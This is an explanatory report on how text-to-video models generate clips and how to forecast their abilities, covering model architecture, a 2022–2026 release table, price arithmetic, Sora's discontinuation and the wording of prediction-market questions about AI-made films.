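# Forecasting what text-to-video models can do and what they will produce

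## How a text-to-video model makes a clip, and what there is to predict

A text-to-video model generates a video clip from a written description. Most current models also accept still images, sound or other video as input, and since 2025 many have generated a soundtrack together with the picture. Meta and Google presented early models in 2022, and clips have since become much longer. MAGI-2, which the Chinese company Sand.ai launched in November 2026, makes up to 30 seconds of video in one run, according to IT之家's news report *Sand.ai 发布视频生成模型 MAGI-2，1080P 每秒 0.5 元*.

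People who train, sell or regulate text-to-video models have to make decisions before they know what the models will do. A developer commits a training budget before the model exists, and a regulator writes rules for clips that nobody has made yet. OpenAI conceded in *Skapa video från text*, the page that introduced its Sora model, that even after extensive research and testing it could not predict all the ways people would use or abuse the technology. Still, some things about a model are far easier to predict than others because of how it makes a clip.

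Most of the well-known models use diffusion, which starts from random noise and removes it in steps until a clip remains. *KVAE* (Shutkin, Parkhomenko and colleagues, 2026) places Sora, Google's Veo, Kuaishou's Kling and the openly released Wan and HunyuanVideo in this family. Other models build a clip from discrete codes, either predicting them in sequence or filling in masked ones. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) lists Google's VideoPoet and Phenaki in this second group, and *KVAE* mentions xAI's Grok Imagine as a large project that predicts codes in sequence.

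### Compression and patches

A raw clip holds too much data to work on directly. Eight seconds of video at 24 frames a second and 1280 by 720 pixels contain 192 frames and about 177 million pixels, each with three colour values. Developers therefore first train a separate network called an autoencoder. Its encoder compresses a video into a much smaller block of numbers (the latent representation), and its decoder turns such a block back into frames.

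*Wan* (2025), Alibaba's report on its open model of the same name, describes a typical encoder. It shrinks the video by a factor of 4 in time and 8 in each spatial direction, and stores 16 numbers at each remaining position. This turns the eight-second clip's roughly 531 million colour values into about 11 million numbers, a 48-fold reduction. *HunyuanVideo* (2024), a report on a model from Tencent, gives the same factors.

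The model then cuts the compressed clip into patches, small blocks that span space and time. OpenAI likens them to tokens, the word fragments that language models process. In Wan a patch takes in 2 by 2 positions of one compressed frame, so it stands for 16 by 16 pixels over four original frames. The count for the eight-second clip goes like this:

- time: 192 frames / 4 = 48
- width: 1280 pixels / 8 / 2 = 80
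- height: 720 pixels / 8 / 2 = 45
- in all: 48 × 80 × 45 = 172,800 patches

Strictly, Wan's encoder does not compress the first frame in time, so the same network can also encode a still image. Its usual clip of 81 frames becomes 1 + 80/4 = 21 compressed frames. The example above would need 193 frames and come to 49 × 80 × 45 = 176,400.

These factors vary from model to model. *Wan* lists one older model that does not compress time, another that compresses it by a factor of 6, and a third that compresses it by a factor of 8. H3, an open model that the Chinese developer MiniMax released in 2026, compresses by a factor of 4 in time and 16 in each spatial direction before taking 2-by-2 patches, so each patch covers 32 by 32 pixels. vLLM's deployment guide, *MiniMax H3*, gives 1344 by 768 pixels as an output size, and an eight-second clip at that size has 48 × 42 × 24 = 48,384 patches. Wan's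 factors would give 193,536 patches for the same clip, four times as many, which is consistent with the fourfold reduction in sequence length that MiniMax claims for its new compressor. Stronger compression does not always reduce the number of patches. Shutkin and colleagues compared encoders with spatial factors of 8 and 16, but they used 2-by-2 patches with the first and single positions with the second, so both gave the same number.

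The computation needed to make a clip depends largely on the number of patches. The network that processes them is a transformer, the design also used in language models, and in its attention layers every patch exchanges information with every other. The computation for attention grows with the square of the number of patches, so a quarter of the patches needs about a sixteenth of the computation. *Wan* estimates that attention can take up 95% of the training time at a million patches. High-resolution video easily reaches that number, according to *Scaling Mixture-of-Experts Video Pretraining for Embodied Intelligence* (2026). A diffusion model also has to process the whole sequence again at every step.

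### Removing the noise

Training teaches the transformer to find the way from noise back to video. The engineers take a clip with its caption, compress the clip, and mix it with random noise in a random proportion. In Wan's version the mixture is

xₜ = t · x₁ + (1 − t) · x₀

where x₁ is the compressed clip, x₀ is noise of the same size, and t runs from 0 (all noise) to 1 (all clip). The direction from the noise to the clip is v = x₁ − x₀. The transformer receives the mixture, the value of t and the caption, and outputs its own estimate u of that direction. The loss is the average of the squared difference ‖u − v‖². To train the model is to adjust its weights, 14 billion numbers in the larger version of Wan, so that this average falls over a very large collection of images and videos.

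To generate a clip, the software starts from pure noise. The transformer estimates the direction, the software moves the noise a small step along it, and the cycle repeats. A single large step would produce a blur, because with only noise to go on, the estimate with the lowest squared error is an average over all the clips that would fit the caption. Each small step narrows that range. The early steps settle the rough content of the scene, and the late ones settle the detail. *VideoEditor-MoE* (2026) explains that Wan 2.2, a later version, uses a separate network for each of these two phases.

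Wan takes around 50 steps. HaCohen, Brazowski and colleagues (2026), in *LTX-2*, timed Wan 2.2 at 22.3 seconds per step for 121 frames at 720p on one high-end chip. At that rate, 50 steps would take more than 18 minutes. Their own model, made by Lightricks, needed 1.22 seconds per step, which they attribute partly to its latent representation. Developers can also train a finished model further so that it needs fewer steps. Pika Labs did this with H3, and the resulting model makes clips in six steps, according to gen-ai.news' *Pika-Labs releases Pika-H3-Flex open weights on Hugging Face* (2026).

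The text steers every one of these steps. A text encoder, itself a language model, converts the prompt into numbers, and the layers of the transformer take them in alongside the patches. This alone tends to give a loose match, so most systems add guidance: they compute the estimate once with the prompt and once without it, and then exaggerate the difference. In simplified form,

guided estimate = u(with text) + s · [u(with text) − u(without text)]

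where s sets the strength. HaCohen and colleagues use s = 3 for the picture and s = 7 for the sound, and add a similar term, with weight 3, that ties picture and sound to each other. These are settings, and a user of an open model can change them.

After the last step, the decoder turns the latent representation into frames. LTX-2 removes noise from picture and sound together, in two linked streams, then uses a second decoder to turn the sound into a spectrogram and another network to turn the spectrogram into a waveform. Many systems also generate the clip in two passes. LTX-2 sets composition and motion at about half a megapixel, then enlarges the result and refines it in overlapping tiles. H3 takes its own 768-pixel result, along with the original prompt and references, and generates the clip again at 2K. MiniMax says this recovers small text that ordinary enlargement can only approximate.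 Testing only the first pass for legible text could therefore underrate the product that customers use.

### The seed and the prompt rewriter

The randomness in a clip comes from its starting noise, which a random number generator produces from a number called the seed. A different seed gives different noise and therefore a different clip from the same prompt. How much the clips differ depends on the model and the prompt. *MAGI-2 Preview*, the documentation for a smaller model that Sand.ai released before MAGI-2, describes a standard demonstration that uses seed 42 unless the user sets another. A separate setting makes key parts of the computation repeat exactly, bit for bit, but slows generation. Without such a setting, the same seed can give slightly different results because graphics chips may add the same numbers in a different order.

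Developers often have a language model expand or change the user's prompt before the video model receives it. They do this because users write short prompts, while the captions in the training data are long and detailed, and the mismatch makes the resulting video worse. Alibaba's engineers instruct their language model to add detail without altering the meaning, to give the subject suitable movements, and to follow the order of the training captions. In one of their examples, the user asks for a camera that follows a motorboat chasing dolphins. The rewritten prompt has a driver with a life jacket, a safety helmet and an excited expression, a few white clouds, and a documentary style. If the helmet appears in the video, it is because the language model added it to the prompt.

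Developers handle prompt rewriting differently. MiniMax calls its rewriter critical to the quality of H3's output, but runs it as a hosted service and left it out of the open release. In one of its samples, a starship scene, the rewritten prompt specifies a cut at 4.5 seconds, the captain's uniform and a mournful French horn. Sand.ai supplies written instructions for a rewriter with MAGI-2 Preview and lets users choose the language model that follows them. Two people who report on "the same model" may therefore have tested different systems, and a company can replace its rewriter without changing the video model. Language models usually generate text with some randomness, so a fixed seed no longer guarantees the same clip when a rewriter is on.

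### Loss, abilities and single clips

A model could score well on its training videos partly by memorising them, so engineers hold some videos back from training and measure the model's average prediction error on those. This error is called validation loss, and lower is better. In *DyLoMo-DiT* (2026), engineers saved an image model at several points in its training, gave each saved version the same video training, and measured the validation loss. After 4,000 steps, each later version had a lower loss than the one before it, from 0.2139 for the earliest to 0.2100 for the latest, a difference of less than 2%.

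Such numbers are comparable only between models that share a compressor, because the error is measured in the latent representation, which differs from one compressor to another. Shutkin and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers adjusted the compressor to lower the diffusion loss. This made the noise easier to remove but the generated output worse.

An ability is something a model can do, such as keeping an object's shape or tracing a path through a maze. A model can lack an ability even if its clips look impressive. For example, in one of the failures that OpenAI published with Sora, a plastic chair did not stay rigid while archaeologists dug it out of the desert. An ability is zero-shot if the model can do the task from an instruction alone, without training for that task.

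量子位's *顶尖商用级AI视频每秒只要5毛！中国开源新势力拿下全球第一* (2026) reports Sand.ai's claim that MAGI-2 filled in a 9-by-9 sudoku on video from an instruction and a picture of the grid. The prompt rewriter was off; if it had been on, it could have solved the puzzle and left the video model only the drawing. The claim is the company's own, and one solved grid gives no success rate. The result would be zero-shot only if the training videos contained no sudoku solving, which can't be checked without access to the training data.

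The question "What will the next model do?" can mean several things. Suppose a developer is planning a larger model, and someone wants to know how it will depict a glass falling off a table.

A forecast may be about the validation loss the new model will reach. This is the easiest of the three to predict, because the loss averages over so many clips and noise levels that random variation mostly cancels out, and because researchers can fit a formula to the losses of smaller models and extrapolate from it.

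A forecast may concern an ability, such as whether the model can show glass breaking realistically. This is harder to forecast than the model's average error, because breaking glass contributes almost nothing to that average, and nobody has a general rule for inferring from the average what a model can do.

A forecast may also concern the clip that one prompt will return, including details such as whether a falling glass lands on its base or its rim. Nobody can know those details without running the model with the same seed and settings, because many different clips fit the prompt and the starting noise determines which one the model produces. The useful forecast is therefore the share of clips in which the glass breaks.

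## Building the record of progress from 2022 to late 2026

Each of these forecasts naturally starts with a dated table of what earlier models could do. Most of the entries come from launch announcements, where the same phrase can describe different things. "Up to 60 seconds" can mean a clip that researchers made in the laboratory, a clip that a subscriber can generate, or thirty two-second clips joined end to end. A forecaster therefore has to define each column before filling it in.

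The table below gives two dates for each model, its announcement and its first use by people outside the company. Clip length is the longest clip from a single run, without later extension. The resolution column notes where the developer enlarges a smaller picture. Prices are for one second of finished video. Missing values are marked with a dash because readers could later mistake a guess for data.

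The dates and features in the Sora rows come from three OpenAI posts: *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024) for the preview, *Sora is here* (2024) for the release and *Sora 2 is here* (2025) for the successor. The clip length and price cut for Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, Google's latest video model, come from Google's announcement, Nangia's *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (2026). Further details come from Mediasat's *Google launches Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, cuts video generation price by 30%* (2026) and from a directory entry, also titled *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (2026), in which TrustList repeats Google's price list and warns that it found no independent test. The details of MAGI-2, the newest model, come from 罗's *Sand.ai发布新一代视频生成模型MAGI-2* (2026). The other rows likewise repeat what developers claimed or offered at launch, so nearly every number here comes from a company selling the model.

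| Model (developer) | Announced | Public use | Longest single clip | Resolution | Sound | Inputs besides text | Price per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make-A-Video (Meta) | Sep 2022 | no release | about 5 s | 768 × 768, enlarged | no | image, video | – |
| Imagen Video (Google) | Oct 2022 | no release | 5.3 s | 1280 × 768, enlarged | no | none | – |
| ModelScope (Alibaba) | Mar 2023 | Mar 2023 | about 2 s | 256 × 256 | no | none | open weights |
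| Sora, preview (OpenAI) | 15 Feb 2024 | never in this form | 60 s | 1920 × 1080 | no | image, video | – |
| Veo (Google) | May 2024 | – | over 60 s, claimed | 1080p | no | – | – |
| Kling (Kuaishou) | Jun 2024 | Jun 2024, as a test | 2 min, claimed | 1080p | no | – | – |
| Sora Turbo (OpenAI) | 9 Dec 2024 | 9 Dec 2024 | 20 s | 1080p | no | image, video | $0.12–0.54 at 720p |
| Veo 2 (Google) | Dec 2024 | Apr 2025, in the Gemini app | 8 s in the app | 4K claimed, 720p in the app | no | image | – |
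| Veo 3 (Google) | May 2025 | May 2025 | 8 s | 720p | yes | image | – |
| Sora 2 (OpenAI) | 30 Sep 2025 | 30 Sep 2025, some users | 10 s at launch | – | yes | image, the user's own likeness | – |
| Seedance 2.0 (ByteDance) | Feb 2026 | Feb 2026 | 15 s | – | yes | image, video, sound | – |
| Gemini Omni Flash (Google); version 1.1 from Aug | May 2026 | May 2026 | 10 s (version 1.1) | 720p | yes | – | $0.10 (version 1.1) |
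| Seedance 2.5 (ByteDance) | summer 2026 | Jul 2026 | 30 s | – | yes | up to 50 references | – |
| H3 (MiniMax) | summer 2026 | summer 2026 | – | 2K, by a second pass | yes | references | open weights |
| Kling 4.0 (Kuaishou) | Sep 2026, early version | Oct 2026 | 30 s | 4K | yes, stereo | key frames | – |
| Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash (Google) | 5 Nov 2026 | 5 Nov 2026 | 15 s | 720p; 1080p and 4K enlarged | yes | image, short video, sound | $0.07 at 720p |
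| Kandinsky 6.5 (Sber) | Nov 2026 | Nov 2026 | 10 s | 2K, enlarged | yes | images | – |
| MAGI-2 (Sand.ai) | 25 Nov 2026 | 25 Nov 2026 | 30 s | 1080p | yes | 10 images, 5 videos, 5 sound files | 0.5 yuan (about $0.07) at 1080p |

### Turning credits into a price

OpenAI did not sell Sora by the second in 2024, so that cell needs some arithmetic. A subscription for $20 a month came with 1,000 credits and one for $200 with 10,000, according to BGR's *OpenAI Finally Releases AI Video Generator Sora To The Public*. Either way a credit cost two cents. *OpenAI reveals new video generator Sora Turbo* (2024) lists 30 to 540 credits for a 720p video and 100 to 2,000 for one at 1080p. If the lowest figure bought the shortest clip (5 seconds) and the highest bought the longest (20 seconds), then

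- 720p: 30 × $0.02 / 5 = $0.12 to 540 × $0.02 / 20 = $0.54 per second
- 1080p: 100 × $0.02 / 5 = $0.40 to 2,000 × $0.02 / 20 = $2.00 per second

The limits advertised for OpenAI's $200 plan were separate maximums that no customer could combine, so multiplying them gives the wrong price per second. The plan offered "up to 500 priority videos", 1080p and 20 seconds. Treating this as 10,000 seconds of video for $200 gives two cents a second, which is at least 20 times too low. The cheapest 1080p clip cost 100 credits, so the plan's 10,000 credits bought at most 100 of them, and only five at the top rate. Some news reports made a similar mistake with the $20 plan, saying it included 50 videos at 720p. OpenAI promised 50 at 480p "or fewer videos at 720p", which fits the lowest 480p price of 20 credits.

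The corrected figure is still an estimate. The $200 plan also included unlimited low-priority videos, so customers who used them paid less per second, while those who left credits unused paid more.

By November 2026 prices were simpler to calculate. Google bills Omni 1.2 Flash at $12 per million tokens, and a second of 720p video uses 5,792 tokens, so it costs about seven cents. Sand.ai charges half a yuan for a second of 1080p video, which is also about seven cents at seven yuan to the dollar. Sora's 1080p price two years earlier was between 6 and 28 times as high, and the newer clips have sound. The range is that wide because of OpenAI's credit system, and a forecaster should keep the whole range instead of picking the middle. These prices may also differ from what the video costs to produce, since a new entrant may sell below cost.

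### What changed inside the models

The two models of 2022 were developed from image generators. Meta's engineers took a network trained on captioned images and added layers that learned motion from uncaptioned videos. Google's Imagen Video used a chain of seven networks. The first generated 16 frames of 40 by 24 pixels, and the other six added frames and increased the resolution to produce 128 frames of 1280 by 768 pixels. ModelScope's tool produced videos that looked no better, but anyone could run it, and the public saw what such models could do through clips made with it, including one of a man eating spaghetti.

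Sora's preview was the largest visible jump, and OpenAI partly explained how it was achieved. The company combined compression, patches and a transformer, as described in the previous section. It trained on clips in their original length and shape, whereas earlier developers had typically cut them to a standard format, such as four seconds at 256 by 256 pixels. A captioning model wrote detailed descriptions for all the training videos, and a language model expanded users' prompts. OpenAI also showed that samples generated from the same prompt and seed at several stages of training improved markedly as computing power increased. It withheld the details of the model and its implementation, so in early 2024 outsiders could see the direction of the trend but had no numbers to fit a curve to.

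Kuaishou took a similar route with Kling: a diffusion transformer, an encoder that compresses space and time together, and attention across the whole clip.

The next large step was sound, which Veo 3 added in May 2025. LTX-2 generates picture and sound together in linked streams, and its method is openly documented. For Sora 2, OpenAI pointed to the use of large-scale video data in both pre-training and post-training.

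The published explanations for the gains of 2026 vary. MiniMax says a stronger compressor cut the number of patches to a quarter. Sand.ai built a very large network, MAGI-2, which has 480 billion parameters according to 罗, compared with 14 billion for the larger version of Wan. Google increased the amount of material Omni can process at once, according to GoogleWatchBlog's *Gemin Omni Flash* (2026). None of these companies has published a test that changes one factor while holding the others fixed, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the improvement came from size, data or compression.

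### Clip length since 2024

In the length column, the best-known figure from early 2024 is 60 seconds, but the leading products of late 2026 stop at 15 or 30 seconds. *Best AI Video Generation Models in 2026* (gen-ai.news, 2026), relaying a ranking by the website MarkTechPost, also puts the standard at 15 to 30 seconds.

Suppose that in February 2024 someone had drawn a trend from Imagen Video's 5.3 seconds to Sora's 60. Length had grown about elevenfold in 16 months, which means that it doubled every 4.7 months:

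L(t) = 60 · 2^(t / 4.7) seconds, with t in months after February 2024

For November 2026, t is about 33, and the formula gives more than two hours of video in one run. The actual figure is 30 seconds. A straight line through the same two points is closer but still predicts almost three minutes.

The error comes partly from the data, because the forecast extrapolates from two laboratory results to a product. But using only models available to users would also have produced a large error. ModelScope offered two seconds in March 2023, and Sora Turbo offered 20 in December 2024. If length had kept doubling at that rate, about every six months, it would have reached almost five minutes by November 2026, about nine times the actual 30 seconds. A forecast that length would stay at 20 seconds would have been off by ten seconds.

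Growth in clip length looks flat only when measured from the best offer of 2024. Released clips became fifteen times as long from 2023 to 2026, but 50% longer from the end of 2024. Google's maximum rose from 8 seconds with Veo 3 to 10 with Omni 1.1 Flash and 15 with Omni 1.2 Flash. That nearly doubled it in a year and a half, but it remained below what OpenAI had sold in 2024. Sber was still announcing an increase to 10 seconds as news in November 2026.

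Cost is a likely reason clips are short, though the developers have not said so outright. With Wan's compression, a minute of 1080p video at 24 frames a second comes to about 2.9 million patches. A 20-second clip has a third as many patches and needs about a ninth of the computation for attention. OpenAI stressed in December 2024 that the model it released was much faster than the one it had previewed, and that the company was still trying to make the technology affordable. Demand may also matter. GoogleWatchBlog notes that 15 seconds is a standard length for clips on social media. Many filmed shots are even shorter, so a customer who edits may prefer ten controllable shots to one long take.

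Every model in the table up to the end of 2024 makes silent video, and every one from May 2025 makes video with sound. Sora took an image or a video along with the text. MAGI-2 takes up to 20 files at once, so a picture can set a character's face, a video the camera movement, and a recording the sound. Seedance 2.5 takes up to 50 files. It can also change a character's hair colour and keep the rest of a 30-second clip, and Omni 1.2 Flash can swap the background or the weather in response to a follow-up instruction.

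Someone extrapolating in 2024 would therefore have expected whole scenes or films from a single prompt, and would not have forecast the features that later distinguished the products. A studio acting on that forecast might have put off learning to edit generated shots, expecting the next model to make editing unnecessary. Some of the actual direction was already visible in OpenAI's report of February 2024, which had sections on animating still images, extending clips, restyling existing video and blending two clips, but none on sound. Reading past the headline number would have helped a forecaster predict editing and reference inputs, but much less so audio.

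Clip length may also stop being a useful column. gen-ai.news' *Visko launches Orbis, a new real-time AI video model* (2026) describes a system that streams video continuously and accepts new prompts while it runs, so there is no finished clip to measure. The article relays the vendor's claims, but if such systems spread, a better measure would be how long a scene stays consistent.

### How errors get into the series

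Developers choose which clips to show. On the page that introduced Sora, OpenAI stated that the model had generated all the videos directly, "without modification", which rules out retouching but not choosing the best of many attempts. A model that succeeds once in ten attempts has a 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, chance of at least one success in 20 attempts, so on a launch page it looks the same as a model that succeeds nine times in ten.

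On Sora's release day, the programmer Simon Willison asked it for a pelican riding a bicycle along a coastal path. Halfway through the clip, the pelican turned into one cycling in the opposite direction (Willison 2024, *Sora*). He did not think this very important, because users were expected to edit and remix their results. One clip proves little either way, but this one is useful because it was an outsider's first attempt, not one picked from a larger batch.

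Not knowing a clip's inputs can mislead forecasters as much as not knowing how it was selected. After Seedance 2.0 came out, a clip of Brad Pitt fighting Tom Cruise spread widely as an example of what the model could make. The software developer Aron Peterson questioned whether it was made from text alone, because one of ByteDance's own examples used a reference video of stuntmen fighting in front of a green screen. If people performed the choreography, the clip is evidence that the model can transfer motion to new faces, but much weaker evidence that it can invent motion. A record of demonstrations therefore needs a column listing each clip's inputs.

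Dates are also hard to record because a model's announcement and release can be months apart. OpenAI released Sora almost ten months after previewing it, and the released version, Sora Turbo, was a different model with a third of the clip length. At first it was also unavailable in the United Kingdom, Switzerland and the European Economic Area. An entry such as "Sora, 60 seconds, 2024" therefore combines the previewed model's specification with the released model's availability. Sora 2, by contrast, reached its first users on the day it was announced, so forecasters cannot correct for the delay by subtracting a constant.

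Open models have an additional date to record, when outsiders can first download the weights. At launch, Sand.ai had only promised to release MAGI-2's weights as soon as possible. A model's name can also stay in use after the model behind it changes. According to TrustList, Google automatically redirects requests for Omni 1.1 Flash to Omni 1.2 Flash from 3 December 2026. A researcher who repeats an old test under the old name after that date will measure the new model, and may mistake the difference between the two versions for an improvement in the old one.

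Advertised resolution can overstate progress in video models, because a jump from 720p to 4K may come from better software for enlarging the picture. Omni 1.2 Flash is sold at up to 4K, but TrustList's price list marks both 1080p and 4K as upsampled, meaning enlarged from a smaller picture. The prices are consistent with this, because a 4K frame has nine times as many pixels as a 720p frame but costs only three times as much, $0.209 a second against $0.07. Sber says that Kandinsky 6.5 produces video in up to 2K, and pln-pskov.ru's *Сбер представил новое поколение моделей Kandinsky 6.5 для создания изображений и видео* explains that a separate model raises the resolution. Kuaishou calls the 4K of Kling 4.0 native, and H3, with its second generating pass, falls between native generation and upsampling. Imagen Video also relied on enlargement, since the network that decided what happened in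 the scene worked on a picture 40 pixels wide.

Long AI-generated videos are often short clips joined together. HKCERT's *OpenAI collapses media reality with Sora, a photorealistic AI video generator* recalls a fake beer commercial from 2023 whose makers used Runway's Gen-2 model in two-second pieces. At each join, the model starts afresh or works from the last frames of the previous piece, and small errors build up. GoogleWatchBlog lists flickering backgrounds and faces that change during the video as the usual signs. The practice continues in a tidier form with Omni 1.2 Flash, which can extend a clip by 3 to 10 seconds at a time up to a total of 30. MAGI-2 makes 30 seconds in one run, but a table that lists only duration would show both as "30 s". In a single run, MAGI-2 can produce either one unbroken take or several shots with cuts between them. Cuts make it harder for viewers to notice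 when something has drifted.

### The Will Smith clip

The best-known informal test of text-to-video models began as a joke on 27 March 2023, when a Reddit user posted a clip, made with ModelScope's tool, of the actor Will Smith eating spaghetti. His face kept changing shape and the pasta moved unnaturally. The clip was about 20 seconds long and joined ten two-second pieces that had been generated separately.

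People have tried the same scene on new models ever since. Veo 3's version in May 2025 had a stable face, fluid motion and sound, but viewers noticed that the spaghetti crunched. Veo 3.1 did better that autumn, and Seedance 2.0 did better still in February 2026.

The scene illustrates progress very well because it combines a familiar face with hands and soft objects that change as someone eats them, and anybody can judge the result. But it is a poor measurement because it has no fixed prompt, no rule about the number of attempts and no definition of a pass. The Forbes writer Dani Di Placido announced in a May 2025 headline that Google's model had passed, and nine months later he wrote that AI had "nailed" the test, this time because of Seedance 2.0. The two verdicts don't contradict each other, since nobody had defined a pass.

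The test has also become less informative. Developers know about it and can train for it. Will Smith posted a parody in February 2024, so real footage close to the requested scene now exists and may be in training data. Some products refuse prompts that name celebrities, so a failure there reflects the filter rather than the model's ability. A forecaster can still use the series as a reminder of how much picture quality has improved, but should not fit a trend line to it.

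### Why OpenAI discontinued Sora

Extrapolating a trend would have been less accurate for Sora than for any other row in the record. OpenAI released a standalone Sora app in September 2025, and it rose to the top of Apple's App Store and reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had. On 24 March 2026, OpenAI announced that it would discontinue Sora. The app closed on 26 April and developer access ended on 24 September, according to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*.

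OpenAI attributed the Sora shutdown to a shortage of computing power. A spokesperson quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026) cited growing demand for compute and said the research team would continue working on world simulation for robotics. Chief financial officer Sarah Friar cited "a lack of compute" and hard choices, but said this was not a "never" for creative tools, according to The Decoder's *Disney pulls out of OpenAI partnership*. OpenAI planned to use the chips for coding tools and business customers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI sets two-stage Sora shutdown with app closing April 2026*. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* relays a Wall Street Journal account that the company wanted the resources for more profitable investments.

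New downloads of Sora were also falling. Engadget cites the analytics firm Appfigures for a 32% drop from November to December 2025, when most apps gain downloads. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reports a 45% drop by January. The Decoder thinks the lack of traction was probably decisive in the shutdown, and also cites copyright pressure and cheaper Chinese models that already performed better.

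These accounts are broadly consistent. A company short of chips will look first at the products that use many of them and earn little. The press has estimated that Sora cost about a million dollars a day to run and had fewer than 500,000 users after its peak. If both figures hold for the same period, each user cost more than $2 a day, or over $60 a month, three times the price of the basic subscription. The estimates are rough and OpenAI has not confirmed them, so the cost per user indicates only the scale.

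The decision ended a deal with Disney, which had agreed in December 2025 to license more than 200 characters to OpenAI and invest a billion dollars in the company. No money had changed hands, according to a source whom Axios describes as familiar with the matter.

The table shows no sign that any of this slowed the technology. Between the announcement in March and the end of November, users got 30-second clips from ByteDance, Kuaishou and Sand.ai, an open model from MiniMax, and a price cut from Google. By October, OpenAI was reportedly considering bringing Sora back as a tool for the film industry and was in talks with a startup led by a co-founder of DreamWorks, according to Alcolea (2026), *Hace siete meses, OpenAI mató su IA de generación de vídeo*, which relays The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora*.

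OpenAI ended the last access to Sora on 24 September 2026, so a forecast made in late 2025 about what Sora could do a year later would have failed. The same forecast about "the best video model" might have come close.

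## Writing forecast questions about video, and how past forecasts have done

Whether AI has already made a film depends on what counts as an AI-made film. FutureSearch (2026), a company that builds AI forecasters, lists two long examples, the 95-minute *Hell Grind* and the 75-minute *Dreams of Violets*. Both took thousands of manual generations and heavy editing. Someone who predicted in 2023 that "AI will make films by 2026" could therefore claim to have been right, and a sceptic could disagree. To avoid such disputes, forecasters write resolution criteria in advance, which are the conditions that decide whether a question comes out yes or no.

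The best-known question about AI films is *In early 2028, will an AI be able to generate a full ...*, by Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten. It runs on Manifold, a website where people bet play money on events. The price of a bet serves as the crowd's probability, since anyone who thinks an event is likelier than its price implies can buy and push the price up. Alexander asks for a high-quality film made from a prompt, such as a 120-minute crossover of Star Trek and Star Wars. The film should be "more or less comparable to a big-budget studio film", but it need not be perfect "as long as it's pretty good". The AI need not be open to the public if someone confirms that it exists.

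### The conditions a film question needs

People leave the length condition loose even though it is the easiest one to write. Alexander's question gives 120 minutes only as an example. FutureSearch restated it with a minimum of 90 minutes, which *Dreams of Violets* would not meet. The film would be long enough for Manifold's *In which year will an AI-generated movie become the first major box office success?*, which requires 60 minutes, and for RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-generated film or episode be released by Netflix, Hulu, Disney+ ...* (2023), which requires 20.

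Quality is much harder to define, so some questions replace it with something anybody can look up. The box-office question requires $100 million in ticket sales within a year. Metaculus, a site that collects and combines people's probabilities without bets, hosts *When will an original, wholly AI-generated feature film rank #1 on a ...* (2022), which requires first place on a streaming service. These criteria leave little room for dispute, but they depend on more than the model's abilities. A mediocre film could reach first place because people are curious about it, and an excellent one could fail because no streaming service wants the legal risk.

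The other solution is to name a judge. Alexander judges his own market, so his traders have to predict his taste as well as the technology. In an older copy of the Manifold page, one trader feared that he would accept a film in which characters' legs blend together. Another thought he might answer no even if AI films existed, because he didn't like them. RAND's question depended less on taste, because official credits, statements by the makers or reputable news reports would show whether AI had generated the film.

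Traders argue mostly about human help. In 2024 one trader described how to make a bad film with existing tools. A language model writes the script and splits it into shots, then separate programs draw the shots, animate them, and add effects, voices and music. He estimated the work would take a couple of weeks and several hundred dollars. Another trader replied that running the steps separately would not count. A trader on the main market later suggested allowing any number of models to be connected, provided that one person could make one film with 20 seconds of prompting, or a thousand films with 20,000 seconds. This rule counts the work on each film but not the work of building the system.

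A stricter question on Manifold limits the prompt to 2,048 characters and disqualifies a film if a person joined the shots or chose the best next shot. But the makers may show several finished films to focus groups before releasing one, so a model that succeeds once in twenty attempts could still pass.

A question that requires public access may come true later than one that doesn't. Under Alexander's wording, a preview like the one OpenAI gave of Sora almost ten months before releasing it would count, but Manifold's *In 2030, which of the following prompts will an AI be able ...* requires a publicly accessible system that costs less than roughly $100 per film. Each prompt in Manifold's question also resolves separately, so a model that can make a courtroom drama but not a sea battle gets credit for the drama.

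Expert forecasts in the press usually lack most of this. Scientific American's *AI Video Streaming Is Coming. Will It Be Watchable?* reports that Tianwei Yin, who co-developed the video software CausVid, expects systems to generate five minutes of video "by next year" and perhaps an hour not long after. His forecast gives a length and a date but no standard of quality, so a five-minute video that slowly loses coherence would arguably fulfil it.

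The table compares four of these questions. The second row is Manifold's *In 2028, will an AI be able to generate a full low-quality ...*. It keeps the rules of Alexander's market but lowers the standard to *The Room*, a famously bad film from 2003. The plot must still be minimally coherent, and the whole film must not be too painful to watch.

| Question | Length | Standard | Human help | Public access | Deadline | Forecast |
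|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold, main market | 120 min, as an example | comparable to a big-budget studio film | film must come from a prompt | not needed | early 2028 | 26% (Apr 2026) |
| Manifold, low-quality variant | same | *The Room* | same | not needed | 2028 | 68% (Sep 2024) |
| Metaculus | feature film | first place on a popular streaming service | "wholly AI-generated" | yes | none, asks for a date | median June 2029 (Oct 2025) |
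| RAND Forecasting Initiative | 20 min | release on one of six services | human-made video allowed as input | yes | 1 Sep 2023 | 1% (final) |

### How the wording moves the probability

Alexander first described the idea in February 2023, in Astral Codex Ten's *Grading My 2018 Predictions For 2023*. He imagined paying an AI two dollars for the crossover film and gave it a 2% chance of matching existing big-budget films by the start of 2028. A year later his market stood at 30% or more. Some of that gap is real disagreement, but the market's criteria are also looser. They replaced "equal in quality" with "more or less comparable" and omitted the two-dollar price.

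A film that meets the standard of the main market also meets the standard of *The Room*, so the two prices have to fit together:

P(good film) = P(at least a bad film) × P(good film, given at least a bad one)

A trader noticed that the low-quality market stood at almost twice the price of the main one, which makes the last factor slightly more than one half. Taken literally, these prices mean that once an AI could make *The Room*, it would have an even chance of making a studio film by about the same date. That seems too small a gap between the two films, and the low-quality market's 68% was more likely a poor estimate. Only about 200 people had traded on it, against more than 4,000 on the main market. One of them complained that because Manifold had stopped lending traders play money, experienced traders avoided tying theirs up for years.

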